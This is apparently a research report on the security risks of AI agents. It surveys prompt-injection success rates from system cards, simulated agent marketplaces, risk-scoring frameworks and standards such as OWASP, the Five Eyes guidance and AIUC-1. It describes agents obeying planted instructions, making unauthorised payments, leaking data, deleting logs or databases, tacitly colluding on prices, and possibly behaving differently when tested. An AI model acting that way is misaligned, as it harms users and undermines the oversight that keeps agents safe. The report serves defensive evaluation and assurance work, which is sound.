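Agents can also cause harm even when none of them makes a mistake. Suppose thousands of households use agents to find the cheapest electricity. One supplier lowers its price slightly, and all the agents switch to it within minutes. The supplier has to buy extra power at short notice and raises its price, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest supplier, which then has the same problem. Each agent would pass a test of whether it finds the best deal.

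Ordinary software has already contributed to this kind of instability. Reid and colleagues cite the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading helped to briefly wipe about $1 trillion off the value of US shares. Language-model agents could act at similar speed in markets where people used to take days to respond.

Sellers' agents can also settle on high prices without exchanging a message. If each agent learns that its rivals match every price cut, it may stop cutting prices. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that in places with two or three competing stations, margins rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms weren't language models, but researchers have since observed similar behaviour from language-model agents in simulations.

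A marketplace can slow feedback loops by delaying transactions or pausing trade when too many agents act at once. It also has to look for price collusion itself, because companies profit when their agents keep prices high and have little reason to report it.

### Microsoft's simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when agents handle both sides of a sale. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, simulated markets of Mexican restaurants and of contractors. The smaller markets had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger ones had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents, received proposals and paid for one.

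The researchers measured each customer's gain as

U = V × F − P

where P is the price paid, F is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 if it did not, and V is what a suitable purchase is worth to the customer. They set V at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average and the agent pays $18, the customer gains $22. If the customer wanted outdoor seating and the restaurant has none, the customer loses $18.

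When each agent received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. Increasing the list from three businesses to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

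The agents also strongly favoured whichever business replied first, accepting the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for fast replies, but in the mildest case it was 4.5-fold: when GPT-4.1 chose contractors, it accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. In such a market, a business could gain more from answering quickly than from lowering its prices.

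The exact figures may not apply to a real market today, because the businesses and customers were invented, nobody learned from earlier purchases, and AI companies have since released stronger models. A company could discover this bias without a simulated market by sending its agent the same offers in different orders. Its harness could then collect offers until a deadline and show them to the model together, in random order. This should remove the advantage of responding faster, and the company could do it without anyone else's cooperation.

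A company or customer may not notice that the other side's agent is a better negotiator. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, employees in its San Francisco office let Claude agents trade for them for a week. According to VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, 69 employees took part, and the 186 deals were worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. Sellers whose agents used the stronger model, Opus, earned $2.68 more per item on average, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. People with the weaker model did not clearly notice their disadvantage. Customers who don't notice a worse deal won't complain, so a marketplace would have to compare the prices that different agents obtain to find out who is losing money.

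## How much does measured risk differ between deployments?

Measuring how much risk depends on the deployment requires testing the same model in several settings. AI companies publish some such tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. These tests mostly measure how often an agent follows planted instructions, which is only part of a deployment's risk.

### One model in three settings

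Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) give separate results for coding, browsing and computer use, in which the agent reads the screen and operates programs as a person would.

Anthropic tested coding and computer use with Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding and 14 computer-use scenarios. Professional testers attacked the browsing agents, with 10 attempts in each of 129 web environments in July and 110 in September.

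The table shows the share of prompt injection attempts that succeeded, first without safeguards and then with them. For coding and computer use, the safeguard was a set of probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. For browsing, it was auto mode, which combines the probes with a check on the agent's actions. All the models used step-by-step reasoning.

| Model and date of card | Coding | Computer use | Browsing |
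|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, July | 7.03% / 2.09% | 7.14% / 5.11% | 31.5% / 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5, July | 0.45% / 0.41% | 0.82% / 0.46% | 29.7% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, July | 0.31% / 0.09% | 2.25% / 1.46% | 0.93% / 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 0.56% / 0.18% | 0.54% / 0.25% | 3.70% / 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, September | 2.68% / 0.39% | 0.18% / 0.18% | 2.09% / 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 9.26% / 2.05% | 0.07% / 0.07% | 2.64% / 0% |

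Measured risk can differ greatly between settings. Without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 66 times as often in the browser as in coding. The most dangerous setting also differed between models. Sonnet 5 did worst in computer use and Fable 5.1 did worst in coding, so a good score in one setting is weak evidence of a good score in another.

An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows a similar gap. VentureBeat reports that it resisted all 200 attempted attacks in a coding test. In a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. With safeguards, that chance was still 57.1%.

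In the browser, safeguards made more difference than the choice of model. In an earlier test of its browser extension, Anthropic found that replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5 lowered the attack success rate from 13.8% to 8.0%. Adding improved safeguards to Sonnet 4.5 lowered it to 1.9%.

### When a different model answers

Fable 5.1's coding result mostly reflects an older model, Opus 4.8, which produced 95% of the valid responses in that test. Anthropic's system passes a request to Opus 4.8 when a classifier suspects that the request involves a cyberattack. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 handled and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered.

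Fable 5.1 may still be vulnerable, because the classifier could have diverted the attacks most likely to work. But a safeguard against misuse clearly sent coding work to a model that was easier to trick. The September tests were the first to include these diversions, which probably explains why Opus 5's coding figure rose after July. A company therefore needs to test the whole product it will use, including any model to which it may divert work.

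### A second test reverses the order

Anthropic also reports Fable 5.1's results on Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which uses 1,804 attacks from public competitions. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked against several models. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds against Fable 5.1 was 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool calls.

Computer use was Fable 5.1's safest setting against Shade but its worst on this benchmark. The diversions to Opus 4.8 can't explain the reversal by themselves, because Opus 4.8 also handled about half of the benchmark's coding runs and resisted nearly all of the attacks in them. The choice of attacks and scenarios can evidently matter as much as the type of deployment, so these figures don't support a general ranking of coding, browsing and computer use.

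OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives one combined figure on this benchmark for coding, tool calls and computer use. Within 15 attempts, attackers had an 8.5% chance of success against Astra and a 27.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol. A company choosing a model for one kind of work can't tell from the combined figure which kind of work the failures occurred in.

### Differences between kinds of action

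OpenAI's card separates results by type of harm. The company tested its models in simulated workplaces where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes likely. The first figure in each cell comes from the model alone, and the second from a model also given a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation.

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% / 7.4% | 6.8% / 4.3% |
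| Data leak | 14.1% / 8.8% | 4.3% / 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% / 8.4% | 1.7% / 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

In these tests, the same model made unauthorised payments far more often than it destroyed anything. The confirmation policy greatly reduced Sol's unauthorised payments but did not reduce Astra's data leaks, which makes sense because an agent that doesn't recognise a disclosure as sensitive won't ask for confirmation. OpenAI designed the tasks to be difficult, so the rates don't predict how often these failures happen in ordinary work.

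OpenAI also tested how agents respond to messages from other agents. It gave an agent a browsing task and access to a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol interacted with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra interacted with it in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour. The messages came from unfamiliar agents, and an agent has less reason to trust those than a report from another agent in the same system.

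Neither company's injection results have a category for customer service. Tests such as τ-bench measure whether an agent serves honest customers correctly, so they can't show how often a dishonest customer would succeed.

### Why older tests became less useful

In 2025, Zou and colleagues ran a public competition in which participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack AI agents in 44 deployment scenarios. They used the results to build the Agent Red Teaming benchmark. By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting scores on it because Claude models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. OpenAI has dropped two of its own older injection tests for the same reason.

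AgentDojo, a test environment from 2024, has separate task suites for office work, Slack messages, travel and banking. Each suite has its own tools and attacker goals, so if a model does worse in banking than in travel, the cause could be the particular tasks rather than anything about banking.

A near-perfect score on a fixed test is weak evidence of protection against new attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) showed this with attacks that broke most of 12 published defences.

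In a newer example from Anthropic's September card, Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios. The success rate against Opus 5 without probes rose from 2.68% to 90.93%, and against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 56.87%.

Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions, because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios it was tested on. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target. This objection is fair for an agent inside a company's network, but less so for one that works on a public code project, where an attacker can practise on a copy, as the researcher who found the flaw in Cline's issue-sorting agent did. Gray Swan had also trained Shade against earlier Claude models and did not let it adapt to the new ones, so a determined attacker might do better.

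### One attempt or many

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, for the same model on the same benchmark, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

The single-attempt figure also can't predict the figures for repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, attackers would succeed at least once in 100 attempts about 99% of the time, so the agent's failures are probably concentrated in certain scenarios, as they were in τ-bench.

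Safeguards can look much more effective when measured per attempt than per scenario. Against the stronger version of Shade, the probes cut successful attacks on Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80% of attempts. But the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes. The probes would therefore help most if the operator noticed the failed attempts and blocked the attacker.

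### What counts as success

Researchers also define a successful attack differently. In the skill-file study, an attack counted as successful if the agent promised to run a command, but Ge and colleagues did not count a promise alone. If an agent agreed to an attack but lacked the permission to finish it, the attack would therefore count as successful only in the skill-file study.

Even one system card can contain very different figures for the same model. In OpenAI's own automated test, 0.21% of indirect injections against Astra succeeded. On Gray Swan's benchmark, which uses different attacks, the success rate was 8.5% within 15 attempts. Gray Swan's benchmark is the more independent check, because OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker like the one in its own test.

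A benchmark's contents can also change. Between July and September, Gray Swan's benchmark grew from 1,130 attacks to about 1,800, and the 15-attempt figure rose from 20.0% to 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 2.0% to 4.8% for Opus 5. Comparisons between companies are also difficult because Gray Swan tested Claude without its special injection safeguards but tested other companies' models through public services that may include some.

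### When a lower rate means a larger loss

None of these rates includes the cost of a successful attack. If an agent faces n attempts, each with a chance p of success and an average cost c, the expected loss is

n × p × c

Suppose a shop has a support agent that can issue small refunds and a coding agent that can publish the shop's software, and each faces 1,000 attacks a year.

| | Support agent | Coding agent |
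|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 5% | 0.2% |
| Successful attacks | 50 | 2 |
| Cost of each | £40 | £50,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | £2,000 | £100,000 |

The coding agent is 25 times harder to trick, but its expected loss is 50 times higher. Anyone can write to the support agent, though, so it might face 50,000 attacks a year, which would raise its expected loss to £100,000 as well. A safety team that reported only the success rate would also miss the benefit of a daily limit on refunds.

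### A security firm's scoring system

Some companies try to combine exposure and possible damage in one score. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026), produced for the security firm Adversa AI, scores 100 agents in ten classes. It rates coding agents and computer-use agents as the riskiest classes because they combine wide access with weak defences. The scores are based on public evidence, including published attacks, about each product's default settings.

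Adversa AI uses these weights:

- **Attack surface:** tool execution 15%, external data 14%, user input 12%, memory 10%, orchestration of multi-step work 10%, reasoning 8%, planning 8%, communication between agents 8%, configuration 8% and output processing 7%.
- **Blast radius, or possible damage:** code execution 20%, network access 20%, file access 15%, credentials 15%, action without approval 15% and access to deployment systems 15%.
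- **Defences:** input filters, isolation, action controls, output filters and monitoring, each scored from 0 to 3 and added together.

The weights are a security vendor's judgement, and they influence the ranking. Coding agents score high on blast radius largely because code execution, files and credentials make up half of that score. Neelou and colleagues report that tool execution explains 76% of the variation in blast radius, but this is partly circular because the ability to run code is part of the score.

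The overall score also behaves oddly. With A for attack surface, B for blast radius and D for defences, it is

B × (A × D / 7 + 5) / (A + 5)

A higher score is supposed to be better, since it represents how much power a company can safely give an agent. A poorly defended agent with A = 8, D = 3 and a blast radius of 4 scores about 2.6, which Adversa labels critical risk. If its blast radius grows to 9 and nothing else changes, it scores about 5.8, which Adversa labels low risk. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful but badly defended agent can get a high score. A buyer should therefore look at the three separate ratings and ignore the total.

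Published attacks also raise an agent's attack-surface rating, so a product nobody has examined can look safer than one researchers have studied closely. Neelou and colleagues warn against treating a clean record as proof of safety.

### The four deployments compared

The table applies the six risk factors to the four deployments. "Measured" means a test or survey produced a figure, "incident" means at least one real case supports the entry, and "argued" means the entry follows from how the systems work. Customer service is the only deployment without a measured entry, although its agents are the easiest for a stranger to reach.

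| Factor | Coding | Customer service | Tool connections | Agent-to-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can put text in front of it | Authors of files, issues and packages (incident) | Anyone who opens the chat (incident) | Whoever runs a connected server or writes the data it returns (measured) | Other agents, and authors of what those agents read (measured) |
| What it can read | Project files and any credentials within reach (incident) | Customer records (incident) | Whatever the user's tokens allow and whatever passes through a server (incident) | Potentially everything the agents in the chain can read (argued) |
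| What it can change or send | Code, databases and software releases (incident) | Refunds, messages and account details (incident) | Whatever its tools allow, and most tool use now changes something (measured) | Whatever it can persuade another agent to do (measured) |
| Can the effect be undone? | Code usually, but databases only with a separate backup (incident) | Accounts slowly, leaked data never (incident) | Depends on the tool, but nobody can recall a leaked email (incident) | A deal with another company may need that company's consent (argued) |
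| Who checks first | A developer who approves almost everything, or a classifier (measured) | The company's code, if it includes the right check (incident) | The host, gateway or server, though many omit checks (measured) | Each organisation for its own agents, which may use channels it doesn't watch (incident) |
| Copies running | Many developers use the same agent, so one attack can work on all of them (argued) | Hundreds of conversations can share one weakness (argued) | One malicious server can affect every agent that connects to it (argued) | Even different models often make the same mistakes (measured) |

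## What do existing standards and audits ask of AI agents?

A company buying an AI agent can ask the seller for a certificate, an auditor's report or a promise that the agent follows official guidance. These provide very different evidence, and much of the advice written specifically for agents comes with no outside check.

| Kind of document | Who checks that a company follows it | What a buyer can ask to see |
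|---|---|---|
| Law | Regulators, and sometimes an outside assessor | The records the law requires, such as a technical file |
| Official guidance | Nobody | Whatever records the company chose to keep |
| Risk list | Nobody | The company's own analysis of each risk |
| Management-system standard | A certification firm | A certificate that the company has a process for managing risk |
| Auditor's report | An independent accountant | A description of the company's controls, often with test results |
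| Product certificate | A certification firm | A certificate for one product, based on tests of that product |

Most companies that sell software to other companies already know the management-system standard and the auditor's report. Product certificates for agents, such as those under AIUC-1, are newer.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 show

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. The organisation decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, chooses controls, and regularly reviews whether the controls work. A certification firm audits this process. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

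If the shop with the refund agent applied for a certificate, the auditor would expect a risk assessment that covers wrong refunds, a person responsible for the agent, and records of how the shop handled past incidents. The auditor would not normally try to trick the agent into paying. The standard sets no maximum attack success rate, so two certified companies could use models as different as the best and worst in Shaikh and Montaruli's test of poisoned tools. A certificate may also cover only part of a company, so a buyer should check that it includes the agent.

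In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the exceptions the accountant found.

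The company writes its own controls, which limits what the report can show about an agent. Suppose one control requires staff to review all access tokens every three months. The accountant checks that a sample of the reviews happened. The control could still pass if a reviewer approved a token without realising that it could delete the live database.

These audits are still useful, because several of the worst incidents involved ordinary security failures. The attackers who stole Drift's tokens did not need to fool a model, and a good audit of how Salesloft stored its tokens might have found the weakness. But a buyer cannot learn from either document how the agent behaves under attack.

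### OWASP's ten risks

In December 2025, OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of security risks that developers can use when planning or reviewing an agent. Most of the ten risks match cases from real products or experiments.

| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Planted text replaces the user's instructions |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | An agent uses a permitted email tool to send out private data |
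| Identity and privilege abuse | An employee makes a payment through an agent with wider permissions |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An agent connects to the malicious postmark-mcp server |
| Unexpected code execution | A bug report leads an agent to run an attacker's command |
| Memory and context poisoning | A website plants an instruction in an agent's stored memories |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges or alters a message between agents |
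| Cascading failures | One agent's invented list sends several others on a useless search |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A user approves a harmful action because the agent explained it confidently |
| Rogue agents | An agent pursues its own course outside its instructions |

The OWASP Top 10 helps a team notice risks it had not considered, but it doesn't set a standard that an agent can pass or fail. A seller who claims to "cover the OWASP Top 10" may have tested defences against all ten risks or only written a paragraph about each. The list also concentrates on security, so it has no obvious place for errors that no attacker caused, such as the wrong fare rule that Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer.

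### Singapore's framework

SingaporeLegalAdvice's *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?* reports that Singapore launched its framework on 22 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority wrote it as guidelines for organisations that deploy agents. The guidelines ask these organisations to assess and limit risks before deployment, make particular people accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly.

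The authority updated the framework on 20 May. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the new version adds case studies from companies and advice on multi-agent systems, agents from outside suppliers, and automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine too readily). The framework is voluntary and offers no certification.

### The Five Eyes guidance

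The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance on AI agents at the end of April 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes it as the partnership's first guidance on agents and counts more than 100 recommendations in its 30 pages.

The guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), divides the risks into five groups:

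- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker takes over its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** the set-up is insecure, for example because it checks permissions only once.
- **Behaviour:** an agent misunderstands its goal, takes a harmful shortcut or follows an attacker.
- **Structure:** a fault spreads between connected agents and tools.
- **Accountability:** nobody can work out which agent or decision caused the harm.

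In one of its invented scenarios, a company runs an agent that sorts customer-support tickets and looks up accounts. The company adds a scheduling tool from another supplier and gives it broad access without a proper review. An attacker takes over the tool, and the agent keeps relying on permission decisions it stored at start-up. The attacker then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions at every call would have stopped some of this, and isolating the agents from each other would have limited the rest.

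In another scenario, someone outside the IT department asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes the logs because its file permissions allow it. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them.

Some of the agencies' other advice relies on weaker checks. They suggest having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and adding a human for the most serious ones. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that models often make the same mistakes, so three approvals may catch few more errors than one. The agencies don't require the approving agents to use different models or evidence.

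The agencies' most cautious advice is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would rule out most customer-service agents, since they read customer records. The agencies also suggest that companies consider removing a pointless process instead of automating it. Their caution is understandable, because they consider today's evaluation methods too immature to validate an agent's security reliably. They also warn that agents may behave differently during testing. But many companies already use agents for sensitive work, and they will find the detailed controls more useful than advice to avoid such work.

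### What NIST has finished

The documents from ISO, OWASP, Singapore and the Five Eyes agencies are published and ready to use, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched in February, aims to support industry-written standards, open protocols for agents, and research on security and identity. It will produce voluntary guidelines.

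NIST also plans control overlays for agents. Its catalogue SP 800-53 lists security controls for US government systems, and an overlay selects and adapts those controls for a particular kind of system. An overlay for agents could, for example, specify whether an agent should have its own account or use the account of the person it works for. In October 2026, NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the project's name to comply with an executive order, so documents about the overlays use two names.

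| NIST's work | State at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Request for information on agent security | Comments closed in March |
| Summary of the responses | Published in May |
| Concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation | Comments were due by 2 April |
| Overlay for predictive AI | Outline published in January for discussion |
| Overlays for single agents and for multi-agent systems | Proposed, with no draft on the project's page |

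The last two rows come from NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. A seller can apply the existing SP 800-53 catalogue to an agent, but can't truthfully claim to comply with NIST's agent overlays.

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats and that security concerns are holding back adoption. Most thought established security principles still applied but needed adapting.

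The most frequent specific requests in the responses, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, included controls written for agents, limited credentials for each agent, and a layer of fixed rules that enforces policy outside the model. Anthropic and Microsoft both argued that official definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. In the PocketOS deletion, for example, the agent used a valid token and nobody broke in. If a company records only break-ins as incidents, its auditor may never hear about such a case.

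In a response, Princeton researchers argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that are 99.9% to 99.999% reliable. An agent performing 1,000 tasks a day would fail about once a day at the lower figure and about once every 100 days at the higher one. The best models in Sierra's customer-service tests fell far short of both figures.

### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU AI Act is binding law, but it doesn't mention agents. Its definition of an AI system covers software that operates with some autonomy and produces outputs, such as decisions, that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. Most agents clearly fit this definition, so the main question is which duties apply to them.

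Since August 2025, companies that make general-purpose models, such as the language models inside most agents, have had to document those models and give information to the companies that build on them. Makers of the most powerful models also have to assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

Other duties depend on how a company uses AI. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and credit scoring. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, make it keep logs, design it so that people can oversee it, and make it accurate and secure. For most uses on the list, the provider checks its own compliance and writes a declaration. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Separately, people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system unless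 this is obvious.

The case for the Act is that harm to people depends on what a company uses the software for. A model that rejects job applicants can treat them unfairly whether it is a simple program or an agent with twenty tools. A company that repurposes an ordinary support agent to screen applicants therefore takes on the provider's duties. The logs, oversight and security that the Act requires are also much the same as the controls that the Five Eyes agencies recommend.

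One argument against classifying agents by use, as the EU AI Act does, is that much of the damage they do comes from their permissions. A coding agent that can delete a live database usually has no high-risk use, so the Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply. General-purpose agents are also hard to classify in advance, because a user can ask for help with a spreadsheet one day and a ranking of job applicants the next. And an agent's provider can't easily document tools that the user connects later. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) go further in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, arguing that the Act's scope doesn't account for agents because it predates their widespread use.

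An agent that scores loan applicants falls under the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, like any other system that does so. Once the high-risk duties apply, the Act seems reasonably suited to unfair or dangerous decisions in the areas it lists. It does much less about deleted databases, stolen credentials and unauthorised payments. Other laws cover some of these, such as data-protection law when personal data leaks, but they don't give a buyer evidence that an agent's permissions are safe.

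### Should the rules depend on the type of agent?

One way to choose controls is by the type of agent. A coding agent needs protection against malicious packages, for example, while a customer-service agent needs identity checks. The alternative is to score what an agent can do and reach, regardless of how its owner labels it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, does this in its Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment, which Liu and colleagues say has four risk dimensions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise note that an agent's risk can vary greatly with its permissions.

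ARC, from the Responsible AI Institute, combines both. It has seven types: autonomous agents, coding assistants, decision-support systems, physical agents such as robots, knowledge assistants, tool-using agents and transaction agents. The user then scores the agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, including its autonomy, the systems it can reach, the sensitivity of its data and whether its actions can be undone. If d₁ to d₁₂ are the scores, the risk tier is in effect

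max(d₁, d₂, …, d₁₂)

where 1 is low, 2 is medium and 3 is high. An agent that acts with no human involvement beyond monitoring is always high risk. Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that a serious risk can't disappear in an average. In their example, a decision-support tool that uses regulated data averages only 1.42 but still counts as high risk.

They also calculate the average score and say it separates low from medium risk, but it can't change the result, because an agent is low risk only if every score is 1, and a single 2 already makes it medium risk.

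For coding assistants, ARC adds 20 abilities, four deployment models that range from suggesting code to working on live systems, and 20 specific risks, such as invented package names and leaked credentials. The abilities and deployment models help the user choose scores, but only the twelve scores and the level of autonomy determine the tier. The type of agent therefore affects which questions the user considers when choosing scores.

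Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring depends heavily on judgement, and their own examples contain two apparent mistakes. They give a transaction agent 1 out of 3 for its authority to act, a score the guide reserves for read-only or advisory systems. The guide gives full authority to carry out transactions a 3, which would move this agent from medium to high risk. They also score a code-completion tool as medium risk, although their table of deployment models puts such tools in the low tier. Since the framework's designers seem to apply it inconsistently themselves, two companies could easily put the same agent in different tiers.

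### A support agent with a code tool

Suppose the shop's support agent answers questions from a help page and some internal documents. Customers often send spreadsheets of orders, so the shop gives the agent a tool that writes and runs short programs to analyse them.

In a system based on agent types, the first problem is choosing the type. Liu and colleagues class customer-facing agents that answer common questions as knowledge assistants, but those that resolve support tickets independently as autonomous agents. With the new tool, the shop's agent could also count as a tool-using agent or a coding assistant. If the shop keeps the original label, nobody has to consider ARC's list of coding risks, even though the agent can now run code on a stranger's file.

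Scoring by permissions deals with this better. The table starts from ARC's example of a knowledge assistant and changes only the scores that the code tool affects.

| Dimension | No code tool | Code tool in a sandbox with no network | Code tool with network access and the shop's credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to act | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Systems it can reach | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ways for data to leave | 1 | 1 | 3 |
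| Highest of the other nine scores | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Risk tier | Medium | Medium | High |

The two versions of the tool could have the same name and description, yet one can damage little beyond its sandbox, while the other could send out customer records. A label such as "support agent with code tool" would not show this difference. The AI Act would treat both versions alike, because the shop uses the agent for customer service in either case.

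However, the shop can't tell what to fix from the tier alone. ARC's examples of controls for high-risk agents include outside validation, continuous monitoring and board approval. None of these would stop a malicious spreadsheet from making the agent run a harmful command. ARC's coding list does include command injection and leaked credentials, which would lead the shop towards a sandbox and narrower permissions. It also includes risks irrelevant here, such as changes to a code editor's settings.

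The most practical solution is to score each agent's permissions and attach each specialised checklist to the tool it covers. Any agent that can run code would then need the checks for running code, and any agent that can issue refunds would need the checks for refunds. How an agent is labelled would matter much less.

Scoring by permissions also has weaknesses. Under ARC's rule, an agent that already has one score of 3 can gain more dangerous tools without changing tier. A strict reader might give the original help-page agent a 3 for the scale of possible harm because it deals with the public, and adding the code tool would then not change its tier. The individual scores are more informative than the tier, as they were in Adversa AI's ranking.

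ARC's twelve dimensions also omit two factors that affect the shop's risk. They don't directly measure who can put text in front of the agent, so a code tool used only by trained staff could score the same as one that any customer can reach. They also don't cover how many copies of the agent are running. A company using ARC should record both factors before deciding whether to approve the tool.

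## How can assurance keep up when an agent's tools and partners change?

An auditor can gather evidence only about the agent as it exists during the audit. If the shop later gives its support agent a new tool, or a supplier rewrites an old one, part of that evidence no longer applies, and readers can't tell from the certificate which part.

AIUC-1 is a useful case because it certifies individual agents, with quarterly revisions to the standard and quarterly retests of certified agents. Its owner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched publicly in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it had $15 million from investors and planned to build insurance, audits and certification for agents.

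### What the certificate involves

A company first decides which agent the certificate will cover. An outside auditor then reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs, while AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of hostile prompts. Schellman (2026), the first authorised auditor, says that it writes the report and AIUC issues the certificate. The process takes roughly four to ten weeks, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. The certificate lasts 12 months if the agent is tested at least every three months.

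The July 2026 version has 51 requirements. They appear in full in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Six of the requirements call for outside tests at least once a quarter. The tests cover resistance to attack, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, invented information, tool calls, and any further risks specific to the agent.

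### What the 2026 revisions added

In January, AIUC clarified existing requirements and added controls for voice agents, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026). The April revision covered MCP, communication between agents, and agent identity, about a year after Invariant Labs demonstrated tool poisoning. The July revision added two requirements that matter most for coding agents. One covers leaked credentials, such as a key that a user pastes into a prompt or that the agent writes into a program. The other covers insecure generated code. For example, an agent should check that a package exists before suggesting it, although this check doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name.

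Under AIUC's controls, a company should restrict tool calls to approved functions and MCP servers, check the inputs and cap transactions. It may also choose to watch for unauthorised changes to a tool's definition after approval, give each agent an identity that others can verify, and require a person to approve sensitive calls. Because these last three controls are optional, a certified agent could lack the one check designed to catch a tool that changes after approval.

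The rules on changes to the agent itself have a similar gap. AIUC-1 requires a company to decide which changes need formal approval and to test those changes before release. Its examples are a new model, a substantial change to the agent's instructions, added or removed safeguards, changes to the user's workflow, and anything that moves test results by about 10%. A new tool isn't on the list. Connecting a new MCP server might count as a workflow change, but a company could also decide that it doesn't need testing.

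AIUC takes a stricter view in its advice to the Financial Stability Board. It lists changes to tools, connected systems, permissions and interaction with other agents among those that should prompt a new assessment. Adding the same list to the standard would be easy.

### Lovable's certificate

Lovable makes a coding agent that builds apps from plain-language descriptions. Its *Setting the standard for agentic development* introduced a white paper on extending AIUC-1 to coding agents and announced an audit for summer 2026. Lovable passed the audit, and Gustafsson (2026) reported on 22 July in *Lovable is now the first AI coding platform certified to AIUC-1* that the process had covered 75 risks and all 51 requirements, and that quarterly tests would follow.

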